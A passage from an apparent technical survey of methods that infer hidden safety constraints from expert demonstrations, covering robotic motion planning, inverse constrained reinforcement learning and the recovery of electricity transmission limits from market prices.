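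For a car or a drone, infinitely many trajectories have a lower cost than the demonstrated one, so the observer has to sample them. Chou and colleagues use hit-and-run sampling, which starts from one such trajectory, picks a random direction, moves a random distance without leaving the set of lower-cost trajectories, and repeats. In the long run, the samples spread evenly over the set. With linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, the set is an ellipsoid (apart from the control limits), and the sampler can find how far it can move by solving a quadratic equation. With nonlinear dynamics, it has to find this distance by trial and error, and the samples take longer to spread out.

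A long trajectory with lower cost than the demonstration is weak evidence about which states are unsafe, because any of its states could be the unsafe one. Changing one short stretch of the demonstration and keeping the rest is more informative. If the changed trajectory has lower cost and differs in only one state, that state must be unsafe. When a trajectory's cost is the sum of the costs along it, a lower-cost stretch always lowers the total, so the observer can sample the stretches separately.

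### How far certainty reaches

Even unlimited demonstrations may reveal only the edge of an obstacle. Any route through the middle of a thick obstacle first crosses its outer layer, which is enough to explain why the expert avoided the route, so the observer cannot tell whether the middle is unsafe too. Chou and colleagues prove that if a robot moves at most Δx in one step, every state that the observer can prove unsafe lies within Δx of the boundary of the unsafe set. For continuous motion, this layer shrinks to the boundary itself.

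A complete outer layer of states proven unsafe would keep a robot out of an obstacle, but the proven layer often has gaps. If the cost is path length, the observer learns nothing about states near the middle of a long straight wall, because every shorter path through the wall crosses more than one of its states.

Dividing continuous trajectories into cells and time steps lets the observer mark cells deeper inside the obstacle, but it may weaken the guarantee. The marked cells are certainly unsafe if no cell is partly safe and the time steps are short enough to record every cell that a trajectory crosses. With coarser steps, the marked cells are only guaranteed to lie within a certain distance of the unsafe set, equal to the furthest the robot could travel during the longest sampled stretch. In a driving test where trajectories lasted up to 19.1 seconds, this distance was at least as far as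 the car could drive in that time, which makes the guarantee almost useless.

An observer who needs a complete map can add a preference for smooth shapes, so that neighbouring cells tend to have the same label. The resulting map is not guaranteed to be correct, but in simulation it reproduced a U-shaped obstacle exactly for a robot that could move freely in two dimensions, and almost exactly for a car-like robot. The cells that were certainly unsafe usually covered much less of the obstacle than this map did.

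### Detours out of habit

These conclusions hold only if the expert's detours are necessary. Suppose the small grid is empty, but the operator used to work in a room with a table in the middle and still avoids the middle out of habit. The three demonstrations are the same as before, so the method marks (2, 2) and (3, 2) as certainly unsafe. A single demonstration passing through either cell would reveal the mistake, because the integer program would then have no solution. Without such a demonstration, the false obstacle fits the data as well as a real one would.

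Chou and colleagues address this by allowing demonstrations to be suboptimal. If a demonstration has cost c, and that is at most a fraction δ above the cost of the best safe trajectory, then only trajectories with cost below c/(1 + δ) are certainly unsafe. With δ = 0.5, the five-move detour still rules out the three-move route, because 5/1.5 is about 3.3, and the four-move detours still rule out the two-move routes. To avoid inferring a false obstacle, δ has to be at least 1, because the habit doubled the cost of the two shorter trips. But with δ that large, the same demonstrations would not reveal the obstacle if it were real. In general, δ must be at least as large as the biggest fractional increase in cost that the habit causes, and the method then misses any real obstacle that the expert can avoid with an increase of δ or less.

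A softer version gives each trajectory costing between c/(1 + δ) and c a probability of being unsafe. Chou and colleagues tried this with people steering a simulated car around a box and between trees. They treated trajectories costing less than 0.9c as certainly unsafe, and let the probability fall from 1 to 0 as the cost rose from 0.9c to c. The recovered map had the largest error in their experiments. The 10 percent margin was an assumption about the drivers that their demonstrations could not confirm. Recruiting drivers with different habits would be a better check, because all of them would steer around a real obstacle. Probabilistic models of the expert are another way to allow for imperfect choices.

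### Constraints with unknown parameters

Grids become impractical in high dimensions. A grid for a drone with 12 state variables, each split into 10 intervals, would have a trillion cells. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) instead describes the unsafe set with a few parameters, such as the edges of a box. It also assumes only that each demonstration is locally optimal, meaning that no small safe change would improve it. The KKT conditions then replace the sampled trajectories.

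Suppose an expert moves a robot from (0, 0) to (2, 0) in two steps, aiming to minimize the sum of the squared step lengths. Stopping halfway at (1, 0) would give a sum of 2, but the expert stops at (1, 1), which gives 4. Moving the stop straight down would reduce the sum fastest, so by stationarity there must be a binding constraint whose normal points straight up. If the obstacle is a box with horizontal and vertical sides, its top edge is therefore at height 1, and the constraint's Lagrange multiplier is 4. Where a path is straight and its steps are equal, the gradient is zero, so the path gives no sign of contact.

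The bend doesn't show how far down the box extends. Even a barrier of no thickness at height 1 would make the path locally optimal, so the observer can't prove that any point is unsafe. If the expert was globally optimal, the stop at (1, 0), which would have given a better path, must be unsafe, and the box must contain every point between there and (1, 1). A second demonstration that stops at (1, −1) would remove the need to assume global optimality, because a single box with its top edge at height 1 and its bottom edge at height −1 contains every point between the two stops. If the unsafe set need not be a single box, two thin barriers would explain both paths.

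The consistent set F contains every parameter vector θ for which some shadow prices satisfy the KKT conditions of all the demonstrations. A state is certainly safe if it is safe under every θ in F, and certainly unsafe if it is unsafe under every θ in F. To test whether a state is certainly safe, the observer adds the condition that it is unsafe and checks that no θ in F satisfies it. The true parameters belong to F, so any classification that holds for every θ in F is correct.

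The proof holds only if the assumed form of the constraint is correct and the demonstrations are exactly locally optimal. If the parameters only shift the sides of an obstacle, a mixed-integer linear program represents the conditions exactly. If they also change the slopes of the sides, unknown shadow prices again multiply unknown coefficients. Chou and colleagues then relax the problem, which enlarges F. The answers remain correct, but more states may be undecided.

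For imperfect demonstrations, the method minimizes the violation of the KKT conditions instead of requiring them to hold. This version has no proven guarantee, because no general rule relates a demonstration's objective value to how badly it violates the conditions.

One experiment applied the method to a simulated bartending robot with seven joints. The method had to infer 15 parameters from five human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. These parameters described the bar's furniture, the tilt at which a drink would spill and the space to leave around a customer. The method recovered the safe and unsafe sets completely and took 17.2 seconds to fit the parameters. An earlier version based on sampled trajectories failed to identify the bar top and cabinet as obstacles. The result is encouraging, but the theory does not cover it because the human demonstrations were not exactly optimal.

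### When the cost is uncertain

The observer can also treat the weights in the cost as unknown. It can then be certain whether a state is safe only if the answer is the same under every combination of weights and constraints consistent with the demonstrations, so uncertainty about the cost can only reduce what the observer learns. The guarantee still holds if the true cost is among the possibilities considered.

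When the expert's cost is uncertain, how much the observer can learn about the constraints depends more on what behaviour the possible costs could explain than on the number of unknown weights. In one of Chou and colleagues' examples, two weights on movement could each be anywhere from −5 to 5. Negative weights describe an expert who wants to take the longest path and might make the same detours in an empty room, so the observer learned nothing about the obstacle. In another version, all 20 unknown weights were positive, so every possible expert wanted to move less, and the observer recovered the whole obstacle from the same demonstrations.

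They also tested uncertain costs on a simulated quadrotor drone. The observer knew only that each of six cost weights was between 0.01 and 3. It had to use six computer-generated demonstrations to infer 23 parameters, including the sizes of two buildings and limits on tilt and rotation. The method started with one box for the buildings and added another when one couldn't explain the demonstrations. It learned the buildings and the unsafe sets better than the sampling method, even though the sampling method knew the exact cost. The two did about equally well on some simpler limits, such as those on rotation.

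### Planning with the remaining uncertainty

A robot that enters only states it is certain are safe may find no route to its goal, so Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) plan with probabilities in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*. They first find the set F of all parameters consistent with the demonstrations. When the unsafe set is a union of boxes, F is too, so they find the largest box in F, remove it and repeat until nothing is left. They then restrict a prior over the parameters to F and rescale it.

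The planner looks for the path with the lowest objective value among those that are safe with probability at least 1 − ε, or for the safest path available. For example, suppose the right edge of an obstacle is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2. A path that turns down at 1.8 is safe with probability 0.8. If the robot bumps into the obstacle there, it learns that the edge is beyond 1.8 and plans again. It can prepare these plans in advance for the places where it might meet an obstacle.

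Chou and colleagues compared this planner with simpler ones in three simulations. The optimistic planners in the table treat uncertain space as free until they learn otherwise.

| System | Demonstrations | Unknown parameters | Measure (lower is better) | Belief-based planner | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor with a payload | 1 | 7 | Constraint violations | 0.54 | 1.30 with sampled constraints, 9.10 optimistic |
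| Seven-joint arm at a shelf | 2 | 6, then 12 | Path length in radians | 8.19 | 18.24 without demonstrations, 143.31 optimistic |
| Quadrotor in a maze | 5 | 30 | Control effort | 1.28 | 6.29 using only certainly safe states, 5.51 optimistic |

The arm swung round the uncertain part of the shelf and hit a box that its model didn't include. Its sensors showed only that some part of its hand had touched something. No single box could explain both this contact and the demonstrations, so the program added a second box, updated its belief and found a path further out. In the maze, flying only through certainly safe space took about five times as much effort.

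The two quadrotor comparisons favour the method somewhat, because Chou and colleagues drew the true constraints from the same belief that the planner used. The comparisons don't show what happens when a habit has made the belief wrong. For the arm, computing the consistent set took 20 minutes and planning took another 5 to 20. The arm's movements were too complex for the exact probability calculation, so the planner used 100 sampled constraints, which removes the formal guarantee.

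### Neural constraints and learned dynamics

The KKT method requires the observer to know the dynamics and the general form of the constraint. Zhang, Chou and Chiu relax both requirements in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026). They train a neural network on the expert's movements to predict the next state from the current state and action. If the form of the constraint is known, they use this model in the KKT conditions.

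The method was tested on four simulated robots, with one demonstration and one unknown number for each. It recovered the squared radius of an obstacle exactly for a quadcopter (64), but gave 0.0484 instead of 0.04 for a swimming robot. For two robots that had to keep their position above −3, it estimated −2.98 and −2.05. All the errors were cautious, making the safe set too small.

If the form is unknown, a second neural network represents the constraint, and Zhang and colleagues return to the idea of cheaper trajectories:

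1. Take a short stretch of a demonstration and change the actions at random.
2. Use the learned model to predict the next 24 steps, without moving the real robot.
3. Add up the predicted reward, including an estimate of what the robot could earn afterwards.
4. If the total is higher than for the expert's own actions, train the constraint network to treat the stretch as unsafe.

They prove that such a stretch must violate the constraint if the expert is globally optimal and the model and the estimate of later rewards are exact. A separate loss, based on the KKT conditions, uses the expert's own states. When they trained the network only on the imagined stretches, it rejected every movement in the test data. With only the KKT loss, it usually accepted too many. Using both losses came closest to the true proportion of safe movements. The KKT loss is only loosely related to the true conditions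 because it treats each movement separately, ignoring the links between time steps. The full version was numerically unstable.

On five simulated walking and running robots, policies trained with the learned constraint violated the true one in an average of 2.8 to 74.3 of every 1,000 steps, depending on the task. ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from recorded behaviour, averaged 82.3 to 170.1. This is a large improvement, but a violation rate of up to 7 percent is far from safe. The constraint network was trained on about 50,000 expert movements per task and no unsafe ones, but the policies were also trained on a further 200,000 movements from worse policies, some of them unsafe.

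Zhang and colleagues also tested the optimality premise directly. Of the imagined stretches that seemed to beat the expert, between 92 and 100 percent violated the true constraint, depending on the task. Violations sometimes appeared only later in a stretch. For a robot with a position limit, none of the selected stretches broke the limit at the first step, but 83 percent were beyond it at the last. These results support the premise for simulated experts, but not for people with habits. They also don't show how much the comparison with the expert contributed, because Zhang and colleagues didn't report how often the rejected stretches broke the limit. Large random changes to a robot's actions may often break it anyway.

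The method also needs an accurate reward gradient with respect to states and actions, because its KKT loss depends on it. A learned model can predict rewards well but get this gradient wrong. For a four-legged robot with a limit on its joint speeds, replacing the true reward with a learned one raised violations from 15.3 to 89.4 per 1,000 steps. Training the reward model to match the gradient as well reduced this to 67.0, but that requires knowing the true reward.

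### Several agents

When several agents share a space, one agent's detour may be a response to another. If a robot swerves to let a second robot pass, an observer who watches only the first may infer an obstacle where there is none. *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games From Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats such behaviour as a game. In a local Nash equilibrium, each agent's trajectory is locally optimal given what the others do, so the observer can write KKT conditions for every agent and look for constraints under which all these conditions hold.

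Even with several agents, a penalty can replace a constraint and leave the behaviour unchanged. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026) studies agents with linear dynamics, random disturbances and shared linear constraints that keep them from colliding. If the agents have the same shadow prices, their equilibrium is also an equilibrium of a game without those constraints and with an extra linear term in each agent's cost.

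## Inferring constraints in reinforcement learning

Chou and colleagues can infer an obstacle from a detour only if they know how far the expert can fall short of the best path, and one careless demonstration can violate any limit they assume. Researchers in reinforcement learning usually model the carelessness instead. They assume that the expert may take any permitted path but is exponentially more likely to take a better one. A single detour is then weak evidence of an obstacle, but a path that the expert would be expected to take often and never takes is probably forbidden.

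*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* defines the field as using demonstrations to infer the implicit constraints that experts follow. Most methods assume that the observer knows the reward. Without this assumption, many combinations of rewards and constraints could explain the same behaviour, as Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) note in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

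### Hard constraints and cost budgets

The forward problem is a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent chooses a policy to

maximize E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ α.

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, c is a nonnegative safety cost, γ is the discount factor and α is the budget. If α is zero, the constraint is hard, and the agent can never take an action with a positive cost. If α is positive, the agent can incur some cost as long as the expected total stays within the budget.

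Under a hard constraint, one visit to a state proves that the state is permitted, but under a budget it shows only that the expert could make the visit without exceeding the budget. For example, if a driver may speed in up to 20 percent of steps, an observer who assumes a hard constraint will see some speeding and conclude that speeding is always allowed.

Liu and colleagues also describe a stricter condition on whole trajectories. A model gives each step a probability of being safe, and the trajectory's cost is 1 minus the product of these probabilities. A trajectory of 100 steps, each with a 99 percent probability of being safe, has a cost of 0.63, so many slightly doubtful steps add up to a serious violation.

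### Ranking constraints by likelihood

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer hard constraints. They start from a nominal model, which contains the rewards and the possible movements but not the unknown constraints. In this model, a path ξ with total reward R(ξ) has probability

P(ξ) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(βR) over all possible paths. The parameter β measures how closely the expert optimizes. At zero the expert acts at random, and as β grows the expert approaches perfect optimization.

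Adding constraints removes some paths. The numerators of the others stay the same but Z shrinks, so each remaining path becomes more probable. If the removed paths had total probability p and include none of the N demonstrations, the likelihood of the demonstrations rises by a factor of 1/(1 − p)ᴺ. If they include any demonstrated path, the likelihood falls to zero. The most likely constraints are therefore those that remove as much probability as possible without ruling out a demonstration.

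Suppose a driver can cross a river by a bridge (1 km), a tunnel (2 km) or a ring road (3 km). The reward is minus the distance, and β is 1.

| Forbidden routes | Bridge | Tunnel | Ring road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Bridge | 0% | 73% | 27% |
| Bridge and ring road | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The driver makes ten trips, seven through the tunnel and three by the ring road. Forbidding the bridge makes these trips about 57,000 times more likely under the model, which then predicts the tunnel on 73 percent of trips, close to the 70 percent observed. Forbidding the tunnel or the ring road would make the observed trips impossible under the model.

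Now suppose the driver makes only one trip, through the tunnel. Forbidding the bridge raises the probability of that trip from 24 to 73 percent, and forbidding the ring road as well raises it to 100 percent. Likelihood alone always favours forbidding everything the expert did not do, as Scobee and Sastry point out. They therefore consider only simple constraints, each of which forbids one state, one action or one feature of the environment, and add them one at a time:

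1. For each candidate, calculate what share of paths would break it under the current model.
2. Among the candidates that no demonstration breaks, add the one with the largest share.
3. Measure how much this reduces the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the gap between the observed and predicted distributions of paths. If the reduction is too small, discard the constraint and stop. Otherwise, repeat.

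For the single trip, the divergence is 1.41 with no constraints, 0.31 with the bridge forbidden, and 0 with the ring road forbidden as well. Scobee and Sastry used a threshold of 0.1 in their main tests, so their algorithm would forbid the ring road after just one trip. If β were 3, forbidding the ring road would reduce the divergence by only 0.05, and the road would stay open. The inferred constraints therefore depend on how precisely the observer believes the driver optimizes.

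Adding constraints greedily may not give the best combination. However, two greedy choices remove at least 75 percent as much probability as the best two constraints could, and any number of greedy choices removes more than 63 percent as much as the best set of the same size. This guarantee covers how much of the behaviour the constraints explain, but the chosen constraints may still not be the true ones.

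In a test on a grid of 81 cells with 100 simulated demonstrations, the algorithm found most of the true constraints. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because that move was so unhelpful that it would rarely appear in demonstrations even if it were allowed. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions could match the data closely even though many of the inferred constraints were false.

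Scobee and Sastry also applied the algorithm to recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They first learned a baseline reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm found an obstacle in the middle, but missed some blocked cells and marked three free ones. The baseline is a good safeguard against mistaking a habit for a constraint, because people would show the same habit on the empty floor.

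The method requires every demonstration to obey the constraints, and its formula for path probabilities is exact only if each action has one possible outcome. When outcomes are random, a path can be common because of luck as well as choice. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to random outcomes using a maximum causal entropy model. Its algorithm calculates the likelihood of a constraint and the expert's risk tolerance together, without increasing the computational complexity.

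### Learning constraints with a neural network

Checking candidates one by one is impractical when a robot's state consists of a hundred continuous numbers. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a neural network ζ that gives each state and action a value between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). The training is a loop:

1. Train a policy to maximize the known reward under the current constraint, with a bonus for randomness so that it behaves like the noisy expert.
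2. Sample trajectories from this policy.
3. Update the network to raise ζ along the expert's trajectories and lower it along the policy's.
4. Return to the first step with the new constraint.

The update follows the gradient of the likelihood that Scobee and Sastry maximize. This gradient is the average of ∇log ζ over the expert's trajectories minus its average over the policy's. The averages cancel where the expert and the policy behave alike. If the policy keeps taking a high-reward shortcut that the expert avoids, ζ falls along the shortcut until the policy avoids it too. An additional term favours values of ζ near 1, to keep the constraint as small as possible.

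Anwar and colleagues aim to learn hard constraints, but their constraint network never outputs exactly 1, so a budget of zero would exclude every policy, and they use a very small budget instead. Training a new policy for every constraint update would be slow, so they reuse old trajectories, reweighted to match the new constraint, until the old and new policies differ too much.

The experiments used two simulated robots, a two-legged HalfCheetah and a four-legged Ant, which earned reward for distance and could move backwards more easily than forwards. The expert obeyed a rule against going further back than position −3. The method matched the expert's performance, but so did a simpler one that added log ζ to the reward as a penalty.

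Anwar and colleagues transferred the constraints learned on the Ant to a different robot and to an Ant with two disabled legs, and only the full method's constraint led to expert-level performance. Robots trained with constraints from the penalty method or an ordinary classifier committed no violations, but those constraints forbade so much that the robots earned less reward than robots trained to ignore the constraint. Matching the expert on the original task was therefore poor evidence that a method had learned the right constraint.

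### The benchmark of Liu and colleagues

Liu and colleagues built a shared set of tests because earlier studies had each used their own. Five involve simulated robots with limits on their position. Two involve driving through recorded traffic on German motorways, with a maximum speed of 40 metres per second or a minimum distance of 20 metres from other cars. The set also includes small grids on which one can see exactly which cells a method forbids.

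The violation rate is the share of test runs in which a policy breaks the true constraint, and the feasible reward is the reward collected before any violation. The benchmark compares the maximum entropy method of Anwar and colleagues, a classifier, a penalty method and a new variational method, which learns a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single constraint. The table shows the violation rates.

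| Task | Penalty | Classifier | Maximum entropy | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
| Driving, speed limit | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% |
| Driving, distance limit | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% |

The variational method did best overall. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the way it makes the policy satisfy every constraint sampled from the distribution. Still, no method was consistently best, and even the variational method broke the constraint in more than half of the Swimmer runs. A low violation rate can also be misleading on its own. The penalty method had the lowest rates in both driving tasks, but its cars left the road much more often than those trained with other methods and earned far less reward.

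The driving tasks use recorded traffic, but nobody knows exactly which constraints human drivers obey. Liu and colleagues therefore trained artificial experts under limits they chose and kept only the trajectories that respected them. They set the speed limit at 40 metres per second (144 km/h), partly because many of the recorded cars were travelling faster than the lower limits they considered. The results show how well methods recover a known rule in realistic traffic, but not whether they can discover the rules that people follow.

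Liu and colleagues tested the effect of expert violations by mixing random actions into the demonstrations, so that 20, 50 or 80 percent of the trajectories contained a violation. The learned policies broke the constraint more often as this share rose. The penalty method and the classifier were affected most. The maximum entropy method was affected least, but its performance also dropped sharply at 80 percent.

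Random movement in the environment did less harm, and most methods tolerated it up to a standard deviation of about 0.1. A moderate amount reduced violations for the maximum entropy method and the classifier because it led them to learn stricter constraints. When the driving task included both limits at once, the violation rates hardly changed but the reward fell considerably.

On the grids, most methods learned a policy close to the expert's, but the cells they marked as forbidden differed greatly from the true ones. They usually marked too many, even though two of the methods explicitly penalized large constraints.

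### Using several tasks

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) explains why learning from a single task tends to produce constraints that are too strict. It describes learning as a game in which one player chooses a policy and the other chooses the constraint that best separates this policy from the expert's. A policy trained with a bonus for randomness occasionally visits every reachable state, so the second player gains by forbidding every state the expert did not visit, whether or not it is dangerous.

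This does little harm on the original task. Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds of the game, at least one of the learned constraints leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and incurs almost no more of the true safety cost. Their result assumes that the true constraint is among those the observer considers, but not that the expert is optimal. The problem appears when the reward changes and the best route runs through a state the expert never needed.

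Their remedy is to learn one constraint c from experts with different goals, choosing it to maximize

Σₖ [J(πₖ, c) − J(πₖᴱ, c)],

where J is the expected total cost, πₖ is the learner's policy for task k and πₖᴱ is the expert's. In the river example, a second driver whose destination lies on the ring road will use it and so prove that it is open. If drivers avoid the bridge even when it is by far their shortest route, the case against the bridge becomes stronger.

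Kim and colleagues tested this in a maze with ten goals. The simulated robot could pass through the walls, but each step inside one had a cost. A network trained on one goal inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Combining the outputs of ten separately trained networks, by averaging or taking the maximum, also failed. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze. This is good evidence that joint training helps, but Kim and colleagues trained and tested on the same ten goals, so the experiment does not measure how well the learned constraint works for a new goal.

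CoCoRL, the convex hull method of Lindner and colleagues, also combines demonstrations from experts with different goals and does not require their rewards. Kim and colleagues object that it limits the learner to mixtures of past behaviour, which could perform very badly on a new task. Their method can permit behaviour that no expert has shown, but only because it assumes the observer knows every expert's reward and has a reasonable set of candidate constraints.

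### Whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is enough

Methods like that of Anwar and colleagues involve three nested problems. The outermost is to find a cost function c, the middle one is to find its shadow price λ, and the innermost is to find the policy that maximizes r − λc. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, question whether this nesting is necessary. According to *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a summary of their work, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning solves an equivalent problem for a broad class of constraint functions. In simulation, it did as well as or better than methods that solve the constrained problem explicitly.

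λ multiplies c, which helps explain why. If the observer considers every positive multiple of each cost function, λc is itself a candidate. The observer can then learn λc directly as a correction to the known reward and skip the middle problem.

The poor results of the penalty methods in the two earlier studies don't necessarily contradict this, because those methods used a logarithmic penalty, which grows without bound as ζ approaches zero. Their failures are therefore little evidence about other kinds of correction. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also ask whether a classic reward-learning algorithm can replace the three nested problems.

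A correction to the reward may not transfer to another task, even if it works as well as a hard constraint on the original one. In the river example, a penalty equivalent to 5.3 km would reduce the predicted use of the bridge to about 1 percent, which fits the driver's ten trips well. If the bridge route to a new destination is still 1 km, but the tunnel route is 11 km and the ring road 12 km, the model with the same penalty would choose the bridge 99 percent of the time, whereas a hard constraint would still forbid it.

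As in the workshop example, a penalty works only while it matches the shadow price. To transfer the constraint, the observer has to treat the learned function as a cost and find a new shadow price for each reward. Kim and colleagues do this by scaling the shared constraint separately for each task. They note that, because of this scaling, their method is not subject to Lindner and colleagues' proof that inverse reinforcement learning can't guarantee safety.

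### States from which failure is unavoidable

Another objection is that the constraints these methods learn cover more than failures. An expert who never fails also never enters a state from which failure is unavoidable, so *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that the learned constraint includes those states too. *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions* (2020) defines a backward reachable tube as the set of states from which no policy can keep the system from entering a target set, such as collisions, within a given time under the worst possible disturbances.

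A car approaching a wall at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop if it can brake at 8 metres per second squared. A competent driver is therefore never less than 25 metres from the wall at that speed, and an observer who learns from the driver will mark all closer positions as unsafe. Only touching the wall is a failure, but the observer cannot learn that from the demonstrations.

Sometimes no amount of data from the same environment can reveal which constraint an agent is following. If the only way onto a bridge is a one-way ramp with no other exit, forbidding the ramp rules out exactly the same routes as forbidding the bridge, so the two constraints always have the same likelihood. They would predict different behavior only if the ramp gained another exit.

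The effect on transfer depends on what changes. If the car has a new destination but the same brakes, the larger set is still correct. It is also more convenient than the set of failures, because a planner can use it to stay safe while looking only one step ahead. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) applies the approach of Kim and colleagues to control barrier functions, which controllers use to keep a system inside a safe set. That set has to exclude states from which failure is unavoidable.

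If the dynamics change, the learned constraint can be too loose or too strict. On ice, where the car can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs 100 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. A constraint learned on a dry road would allow it to travel at that speed 50 metres from the wall, where it could no longer avoid a crash. A constraint learned on ice would be needlessly strict on a dry road. An observer who knew where the wall was could calculate the right constraint for each surface, but would first have to separate the failures from the states that lead to them.

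Anwar and colleagues transferred constraints between robots with different bodies. For one transfer, they trained the constraint network on position alone, so it could not learn a stopping distance that depends on speed. This restriction may have helped the constraint transfer, but it would also prevent a network from accounting for a fast robot's need to brake early.

### How much data the methods need

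For the shared constraint to identify safe behaviour everywhere, Kim and colleagues show that the observer may need as many distinct optimal experts as there are combinations of state and action. On a grid of 100 cells with four actions, that is 400 experts, each held back by the constraint. They regard this as too much to ask and prove a weaker result for new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the old ones. The number of tasks it requires is proportional to

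log(|F|/δ) · (2T)²/ε²,

where |F| is the number of candidate constraints, T is the length of a task, ε is the allowed error in estimating how well each constraint separates the learner from the expert, and δ is the probability of exceeding that error. Considering many more constraints adds little to the requirement, but doubling the length of the tasks quadruples it. The guarantee also holds only on average over tasks, so a policy could still be unsafe on an unusual one.

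Besides demonstrations, the observer needs samples of how the environment responds to actions. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration In Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the efficiency of existing sampling strategies is unclear, and propose an exploration strategy with guaranteed efficiency, based on the set of feasible costs. Choosing samples carefully can help because some facts about the environment matter more than others. An observer who doesn't know how long the bridge route is can't tell whether the driver's avoidance of it indicates a constraint. But once the observer knows that another route is 50 km long, measuring it more precisely adds almost nothing, since the driver would avoid it even if it were allowed.

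Recovering the whole set of explanations may still take too many samples in a large environment. Junca and Leiva report that the number of samples needed to learn every ordinary cost function that fits the expert's behavior grows steeply with the number of states. A safety cost also has a separate value for each state and action unless the observer restricts its form, so inferring constraints is probably similarly difficult.

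## Recovering transmission constraints from electricity prices

Most of the methods so far must infer shadow prices along with the constraints, which is hard because these unknowns are multiplied together. Some electricity markets publish shadow prices, so an observer can recover the coefficients of hidden transmission constraints by solving linear equations.

### How the market sets prices

In these markets, an operator collects offers from power plants and bids from buyers, often every five minutes, and finds the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading any transmission line. The price at each location is the shadow price of demand there, which is the cost of supplying one more unit.

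Suppose plants in the west offer power at 20 per unit and plants in the east at 50. All the demand, 100 units, is in the east, and the line between the two can carry 60. The operator buys 60 units from the west and 40 from the east. Because the line is full, one more unit of demand would cost 20 to supply in the west but 50 in the east, and these are the prices in the two zones. If the line could carry one more unit, western power would replace a unit of eastern power and save 30, which is the line's shadow price. *Strategic Data Center Load Shifting* (2025) uses a two-zone model of this kind to study the effects of data centres moving demand between zones.

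The price difference shows that the line is full, but not how much it carries. To find the limit, the observer also needs the dispatch, which records how much each plant produces. The west produces 60 units and uses none, so the limit must be 60. If the line could carry more than 100, the west would supply everyone and both prices would be 20. The observer would then learn only that the limit is at least 100.

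Larger grids need a measure of how each location affects each line. Let hₖᵢ be the change in the flow on line k when location i feeds in one more unit and a fixed reference location takes it out. Ignoring losses and treating power flow as linear, the operator's problem is:

minimize Σᵢ cᵢgᵢ
subject to Σᵢ gᵢ = Σᵢ dᵢ,
Σᵢ hₖᵢ(gᵢ − dᵢ) ≤ Fₖ for every line k,
0 ≤ gᵢ ≤ Gᵢ for every location i.

At location i, gᵢ is the power produced, cᵢ is its offer price, Gᵢ is the generation capacity and dᵢ is the demand. Fₖ is the limit of line k, and a line that can reach its limit in either direction counts as two constraints.

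Now add one unit of demand at location i. Supplying it at the reference location would cost λ, the system price. Taking it out at location i instead changes the flow on line k by −hₖᵢ. If hₖᵢ is positive, this frees capacity worth hₖᵢ times the line's shadow price, μₖ. If hₖᵢ is negative, it uses capacity. The price at location i is therefore

pᵢ = λ − Σₖ μₖhₖᵢ.

Only congested lines affect prices, since the others have a shadow price of zero. With the west as the reference location, λ is 20. A unit fed in in the east and taken out in the west reduces the eastward flow by 1, so the eastern price is 20 − 30 × (−1) = 50.

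### Power that takes two routes

Adding a third location, the north, makes the example more realistic. Identical lines now connect each pair of locations, and the north has no plants or demand. No one can choose which line the power takes. Two thirds of what the west sells to the east flows along the direct line, and the other third takes the route through the north, which is twice as long.

Suppose demand in the east is 90 and the direct line can carry 40. The west can then sell 60 units, and the east produces the other 30. One more unit of capacity on the direct line would let the west sell another 1.5 units, each saving 30, so the line's shadow price is 45. With the east as the reference location, the prices are as follows.

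| Location | Effect on the direct line | Price |
|---|---|---|
| West | 2/3 | 50 − 45 × 2/3 = 20 |
| North | 1/3 | 50 − 45 × 1/3 = 35 |
| East | 0 | 50 |

No plant offers power at 35. To supply one more unit to the north without overloading the direct line, the operator would have to buy half from the west and half from the east.

An observer who sees the three prices and the shadow price can calculate the west's effect, (50 − 20)/45 = 2/3, and the north's, (50 − 35)/45 = 1/3. The limit follows from the dispatch, because 2/3 of the west's 60 units is 40.

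### The Midwest market

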